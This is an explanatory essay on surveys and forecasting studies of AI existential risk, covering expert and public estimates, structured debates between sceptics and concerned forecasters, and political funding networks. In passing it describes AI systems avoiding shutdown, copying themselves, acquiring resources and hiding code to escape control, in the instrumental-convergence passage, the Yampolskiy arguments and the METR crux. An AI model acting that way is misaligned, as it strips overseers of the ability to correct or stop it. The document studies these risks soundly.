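Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had 2,778 respondents in the 2023 round of their survey. One version of their question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who saw that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Half of them said 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent,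 which shows that the profession is divided.

The question covers more than extinction. Someone who expects people to live comfortably but lose all control over their future could give a high number without expecting anyone to die. Another version of the question already had a median of 10 per cent in 2023, so the 2024 result doesn't prove that worry doubled in a year.

Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. In 2023 the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, and 15 per cent responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author answers that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that respondents were paid volunteers from every part of the field, few of whom specialised in the subject. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5 per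 cent among those who had given the matter little or very little thought, so people with a particular interest in it can't have produced the result.

The same finding means many of the respondents whose answers produced the 5 per cent figure had hardly considered the question. The survey is good evidence that worry is common among AI researchers, but weak evidence of how large the risk is. AI Impacts likewise treats the numbers as rough estimates, and argues they are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

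Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean. The organisers attribute the difference partly to who came, and partly to changes in the question's wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", differ so much. LeCun's is effectively zero, while that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence, is 99 per cent. Field found two clusters of opinion. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises them, one group sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low p(doom), while the other sees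 it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one.

The experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Field concludes that gaps in knowledge affect how people judge the risk. But the cause could run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to learn the terms used to discuss it. The choice of questions may also matter, since accelerationists might do better than safety advocates on a test about Hayek.

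The much larger AI Impacts survey also found no difference in the median between people who had thought little about the subject and everyone else. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right. Unfamiliarity may explain why some experts are indifferent, but it can't explain LeCun's views, because he has argued about these ideas in public for years.

Researchers' views on policy are separate from their estimates of risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority includes both people who want a brief delay and people who want a ban. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces a finer scale from Field's survey, which let respondents say whether humanity should build AGI never, eventually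 but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Only the last answer is clearly accelerationist.

### When experts expect AI to match top professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction risk, now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked when AI would be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's answer was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

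Those dates are conditional. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such AI existed, and the median answer was 80 per cent. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. Combining the two medians gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in the late 2050s. But on the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen before 2039.

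The question also has panellists predict each other's answers, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will happen. The institute once reported a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, when the average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. It corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

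When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest METR time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the rise that experts expected over eight months had therefore come in under three weeks. This suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress in 2026, though a single case is weak evidence about 2050.

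Panellists revise their views, though usually not by much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

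### What AI company staff and the public expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Its co-authors include Charles Jones, whose models of growth and extinction appear above. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August 2026.

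| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable work task to a quarter of the time or less (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 (employed adults) | 28% | 75% |
| Growth in US GDP in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

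The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues find that the groups differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become and how much time they think it saves. The public isn't especially sceptical either, since growth of 5.4 per cent would be more than double the usual American rate.

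Anthropic's staff may know better, because they use models that nobody else has seen. They may also be biased, because they own part of a company whose value depends on those models, and because people who expected little from AI probably wouldn't have joined. Many write software, the work AI does best, and METR's early trial showed that programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. But the comparison doesn't measure the gap between accelerationists and safety advocates, because many people at Anthropic expect very fast progress and are frightened by it.

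In a June survey of 3,488 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The figures were almost the same a year earlier. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index, built from an October poll of over 7,300 adults, that put sentiment towards AI at 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy more than it helps employment.

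Experts are usually more hopeful about AI than the public. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described the gap between the public and AI insiders as "night and day". On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. This is compatible with a majority of researchers wanting to slow down, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think that moving too fast would spoil that outcome.

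### Whether opinion divides by party

Democrats and Republicans differ only moderately over AI regulation. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 American adults for Anthropic. Over 70 per cent said the government should play a role in regulating AI, with 79 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans agreeing, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. The sample is so large that chance can't explain the 11-point gap, but large majorities of both parties supported a government role. FeedBagel's *Anthropic Public Record survey* reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI did not split Americans heavily by party, region or education on most questions.

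The question is worded so mildly that even a supporter of a single light national law overriding stricter state laws could agree that government should "play a role". Respondents most wanted action on privacy, child safety and companies' liability for harm, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics researchers than to fears of extinction. Anthropic also has an interest in regulation, and the poll predates the events of 2026. The poll is still strong evidence against the idea that ordinary Republicans are accelerationists. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used.

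### Where the arguments diverge

Surveys record what people conclude but seldom how they got there. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to recover the reasoning from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of interviews with technologists and scientists that often last two or three hours. They covered almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026, using language models at each stage:

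1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They extracted each conclusion and the premises behind it, including premises the guest had left unstated.
3. They labelled each premise as causal, forecast, factual, evaluative or definitional.
4. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and asked whether one person could hold both.
5. If not, they looked for premises that clashed. They called a clash a "root" if it would remain even after the speakers had settled the others.

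Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic did each task separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same guest. The models classified 82 per cent of the resulting 9,182 pairs as conflicting. The share of root disagreements that each type of premise accounted for was quite different from its share of all premises. The two shares would be the same if clashes fell at random.

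| Type of premise | What it asserts | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One thing brings about or prevents another | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Something will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Something is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What a term covers | About 5% | About 4% |

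Guests cited facts more than anything else but disagreed about them only half as often as expected by chance. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often. Once the researchers allowed for topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of premises, though pessimists used slightly more of them.

Pessimists most often argued, as 12 guests did, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Many also said that the technology was advancing faster than people's ability to oversee it. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 guests, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Other optimists held that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is engineered rather than evolved. The capability gains of 2026 count against the first optimistic argument but have little bearing on the second.

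The same method gave different results for other topics. Forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs, where guests mostly disputed whether new work would replace the old as it had in the past. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. This suggests the method can detect a conflict of values, although the companionship debate was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

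### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method with LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared in separate episodes. LeCun concludes that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He expects engineers to build systems as smart as a cat first and to add guardrails as they go. If some AI systems go rogue, he argues, good ones can fight them. He says engineers made turbojets reliable by refining the design over decades, without ever finding a general principle of safe turbojets.

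Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and compares such a guarantee to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. Mathematical proof can't give complete certainty about a system that rewrites itself, and such a system could hide parts of its code elsewhere. People can recover from an ordinary security failure, but losing control of a superintelligence could cause extinction.

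The models found seven clashes between these arguments and classed three as roots:

- **A forecast:** whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.
- **A causal claim:** whether good AI systems can stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent.
- **A factual claim:** whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to new technologies, applies to disasters that allow no second chance.

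The other four clashes, including the one between turbojets and perpetual motion, depended on the forecast. Koçak and colleagues say this reduces a confusing argument to "three specific, researchable questions". They also say the two men don't disagree about values, because both consider extinction unacceptable.

LeCun's forecast and Yampolskiy's don't strictly contradict each other, because a system could improve gradually for years and then begin to modify itself. The causal and factual roots may be a single disagreement counted twice, since in both a claim of LeCun's is opposed to the premise that there is no second chance.

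Even the two conclusions are compatible. Aviation is a manageable risk, though nobody can guarantee that no aircraft will ever crash. Someone could likewise believe that AI risk is manageable in LeCun's sense and that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee in Yampolskiy's sense. LeCun and Yampolskiy may differ over how much certainty people should demand before building something that could kill everyone. This is again a dispute about the burden of proof, and it is a question of values. Two people can both call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about whether a 1 per cent chance of it is acceptable.

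### How far to trust the method

Unstated premises are the main difficulty. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models supplied. Guests left premises about values unstated more often than any other type, in 42.5 per cent of cases. Koçak and colleagues argue that recovering these premises keeps them from missing hidden conflicts of value, but this works only if the models infer the premises well. If a model supplies something bland, such as "human extinction is bad", both sides appear to hold the same value and the analysis misses the conflict.

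The models' training also affects how they interpret the debate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts extinction question, and warned that their answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. Models trained on the standard arguments may attribute them to a guest who meant something else. Using models from three developers only partly reduces this problem, since they learned from much of the same text.

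Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. They compared the arguments with model-written summaries, so they could have missed distortions in the summaries themselves. The percentages also depend on a later step, in which models decided which premises clashed and which clashes were roots. For that step, the paper reports how often the models' answers matched, but matching answers can still be wrong.

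One podcast is a narrow sample. Fridman chooses the guests and favours scientific and technical questions, which may lead guests to talk more about mechanisms and forecasts than about values. The pairs also span eight years. A guest who saw no near-term path to superintelligence in 2019 may be counted as disagreeing with one who said in 2025 that it was coming, though the first might since have changed his mind. That would inflate the share of disagreements about forecasts. The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled conclusions, not guests, and a guest with several conclusions may be repeating one idea.

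The models labeled the roboticist Sergey Levine's view that today's dangers come from unreliable systems and human misuse as "optimistic" on existential risk. A person with that view might well want strict regulation, so "optimistic" doesn't mean accelerationist here either. The study is therefore more useful for understanding why people disagree about the danger than why they disagree about laws.

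The reasons people give in public may also differ from the ones that move them. A company founder on a popular podcast has customers and investors listening, and a campaigner has supporters. Koçak and colleagues accept this and say they analyse only expressed reasoning. They point out that months of direct discussion between opposing forecasters also showed that the dispute was mainly about forecasts and causal beliefs. That independent result makes their broad finding credible, though not their exact percentages.

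Their main worry is that disputes that now rest on forecasts and causal claims "may harden into conflicts of identity and value", which evidence is much less able to settle. The modest party gap suggests that this hasn't yet happened among American voters. It is more plausible among the activists and investors who call each other doomers and boosters, because people who have built a reputation on a forecast have more to lose by revising it.

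### People who changed their minds

Some well-known people have publicly revised their forecasts. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of the field's leading figures, announced a similar change on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

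A major reason for Patel's new dates was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress ought to move a forecast, but the new dates depend on whether it will spread to work that is harder to check, where METR found slower gains.

Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their forecasts forward in 2026, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that they and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic had pushed theirs back during 2025. It tracks named individuals because an average can shift merely when different people answer. The reversals are mildly reassuring, since people defending an identity would probably move their forecasts in only one direction.

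People can come to expect an AI catastrophe sooner without thinking it more likely. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *The Economics of p(doom)* had already listed his p(doom) as about 50 per cent in 2025. He had long thought catastrophe quite likely, but now he thought it could come sooner.

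Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize with Barnett, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. His median is a decade later than Patel's date and a decade earlier than the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who were answering a somewhat different question.

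A 20 per cent chance within about two years is also high for someone on the slower side of the argument. If such an explosion had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk from that route alone would be 2 per cent. In the worked example above, a 2 per cent risk justifies acting now if a government can learn nothing by waiting, but not if it can count on a reliable warning and couldn't repeal an early rule.

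## Structured debates: do the two sides persuade each other?

Hinton and Patel changed their forecasts after watching AI improve. Argument alone seems to have much less effect. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice paid people with opposing views to spend weeks or months discussing their disagreement, and both times the two sides finished nearly as far apart as they began.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

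The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. They joined teams, made forecasts about threats to humanity and argued about them, mostly in writing.

Paying people for accuracy works badly when the question is whether humanity will survive the century. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback comes slowly and good early signs are hard to find. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament's organisers therefore used most of the prize money to reward arguments that persuaded other people, forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct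 guesses about what other participants would say.

In the table, a catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI rows cover only the AI experts and come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on its follow-up study.

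| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute contacted some of them again, and most kept their forecasts.

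Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions. He met many superforecasters who thought AI was the latest hype, and nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the reasoning by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

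The experts weren't a neutral sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The forecasts may also depend on how the questions were worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters.

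Most of the disagreement remained even when the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 per cent, still a third of the experts' figure.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

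| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong every time. All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count them as something like a single surprise, which favours the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, multiplying their four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

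Experts did not have that advantage on other subjects. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat simple forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends.

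The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The test is weak because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and benchmark scores don't measure danger.

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for 2025 in a later exercise with different people were about right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

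### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people, one topic and much more help. It used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a journal version of the work.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and given good reasons. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the study.

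The sceptics and the concerned participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant also had a one-to-one call with an opponent, in which both tried to summarise the other's position. Sceptics read essays on AI risk by Karnofsky and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

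Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI. Only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned in a debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

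Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. In a closing survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group had. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the tournament's critics had blamed a lack of time and contact, and more of both made little difference.

### What a crux is worth

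Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute collected forecasts that took about ten minutes each on 33 of them, and forecasts that took about an hour each on four questions. Nearly all the questions were about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk from AI if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR (then ARC Evals) or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's value with the middle-ranked pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

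| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe as things stand | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if testers find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To combine the two chances in the first row, the method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17 per cent. The expected gap is then

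0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is about one point less than now. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 5.35 per cent or 1.2 points, because the study measures disagreement in another way. It adds up what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. If p is Blake's forecast and q is Yael's, the sum is

D = (q − p) × [ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]

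D is 1.135 now, and would rise to 1.603 if testers found the abilities and fall to 0.923 if they didn't. The weighted average of those two outcomes is 1.074, a little over 5 per cent below the current value.

Blake and Yael would move further apart if the dangerous abilities appeared, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. They would move closer together only in the more likely case, where testers don't find them and Yael becomes less worried.

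The convergence also depends on their disagreement about how likely the discovery is. If both had said 31.5 per cent, Yael's expected forecast would be 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9 per cent, the same as the current forecast. In general, on either measure, two people who give an event the same probability can't expect its outcome to bring them closer. This helps to explain why short-term cruxes narrow the disagreement so little, since the tournament had found surprisingly high agreement on 45 short-term indicators between the people most and least worried about AI.

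| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned group's median chance | Expected change in a typical pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | −5.35% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient at a major benchmark within a month | 2% | 15% | −1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | −0.09% |
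| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | +1.64% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 20% | +10.33% |

The answer to the last question would probably widen the gap between the groups. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 per cent if those researchers became less worried, but would rise if they didn't, which both groups thought more likely. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case.

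These values depend on people knowing how they would react, and there are signs that they don't. One question concerned two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that this would raise their estimate of the risk to 37 per cent. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the answer was 17 per cent, lower than their starting estimate, though individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them that spring because governments had started to take notice.

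Most of the cruxes are still open because they run to 2030. AI's progress in mathematics may already have settled the question about new problems, but neither group expected the answer to change its view much. METR's 2026 judgement that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe doesn't settle the best crux, because that crux is about three specific abilities. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

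### Why so few people moved

Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable. The main arguments about AI risk are public, and someone who has already weighed them learns little by hearing them again. A well-informed person's disagreement is also evidence, but only for someone who trusts that person's reasoning, and these groups mostly didn't trust each other's reasoning.

They also started from different assumptions about how the world changes. Sceptics thought that large changes usually take a long time and that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. This difference can account for most of the gap between their estimates. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent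 chance given the ones before, the risk is 0.24 per cent. If survival requires five things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the risk is 67 per cent. Neither the 30 nor the 80 per cent seems extreme, and no event before 2030 is likely to show which assumption is right.

Much of the rest of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in wellbeing.

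| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Medians of separate questions don't have to add up. The similar totals are not very reassuring, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years. But they suggest that many sceptics had more doubts about when the danger would arrive than about whether it was real. If the sceptics are right about the timing, people have centuries to prepare, which is a good reason to feel less urgency now.

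Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation of the tournament, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

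The second finding looks like a bias, but an honest person who expected AI to become dangerous in 2045 and not before would also produce the first. The institute also found that people who were good at guessing others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Their accuracy could be a sign of good judgement, but most participants gave low estimates, so anyone who gave a low one and assumed that others agreed would have scored well.

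Group loyalty may have played a part. A participant in the tournament suspected that strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". In the second study, the short-term question that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. One sceptic, given the name Gus, explained that alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely to see a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence than to simply follow their group, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

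The institute's choice of participants made changes of mind even less likely. It wanted people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views well, and such people have usually thought about the subject for a long time. Someone who had never considered AI risk might have changed their views much more in 80 hours. The groups may also have differed in temperament, since sceptics spent longer on each question and met more of their deadlines, but the institute didn't measure personality.

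### Forecasters, lobbyists and officials

Both sides were willing to revise their risk estimates. Concerned participants lowered theirs when governments reacted to GPT-4, and the median sceptic would have gone from 0.1 to 1 per cent if testers had found models that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. But participants expected events to change their minds, and few such events happened during the eight weeks of argument.

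None of the participants were lobbyists or officials. The study reported their views under invented names, and few had customers, donors or voters to please. Their disagreement lasted, so people can keep disagreeing widely about AI risk without a financial interest in doing so. Lobbyists may be harder to persuade because clients pay for their position, while officials may be easier to persuade, at least on policy, because they can accept a compromise without changing their forecasts.

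The sceptics weren't accelerationists either. Several called their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. One said that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

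## Money and motives: what funding records show

Accelerationists and AI safety advocates often publicly accuse each other of holding their positions because someone is paying them to. Accelerationists most often allege regulatory capture, in which established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. If warnings about catastrophe lead to audits and licences that only a few large companies can afford, the warnings help those companies keep start-ups out.

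Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists two other versions of this claim: that the warnings advertise the product, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work, and that they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. David Sacks has instead blamed philanthropists, and spoke in 2025 of "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) traced the money he meant largely to effective altruists. A few weeks earlier, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting for themselves or for billionaires behind the scenes, according to Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

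Safety advocates reply that opponents of regulation are protecting their investments. A venture capital firm does better if the companies it invests in can grow quickly under a single national law with few restrictions. A chip maker sells more when companies build more data centres, and loses customers when governments restrict exports.

### Two political networks

Much of the money in American AI politics goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate with candidates. Some goes through 501(c)(4) non-profits, which can keep their donors secret but can't make election campaigning their main activity.

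Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with a promise of $100 million for AI-friendly candidates of both parties. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks official filings, shows that the network's super PACs disclosed raising $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Together, these four people gave 93 per cent of the disclosed money.

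Safety advocates founded a rival network, Public First, a few months later. Anthropic gave the network's parent non-profit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic had ruled out using the first gift for campaign advertisements, but many newspapers assumed it would pay for them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only after reporters asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. The misunderstanding probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for its rival.

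The restriction is also looser than it sounds. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. Tax rules may well treat that advertisement as education. Anthropic's money can also pay for the group's other work, which frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's staff gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

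| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million (not for elections) |
| Total raised, by its own account | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |
| Spending on candidates in Citation Needed's tracker | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races (before the election) |
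| Largest single item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

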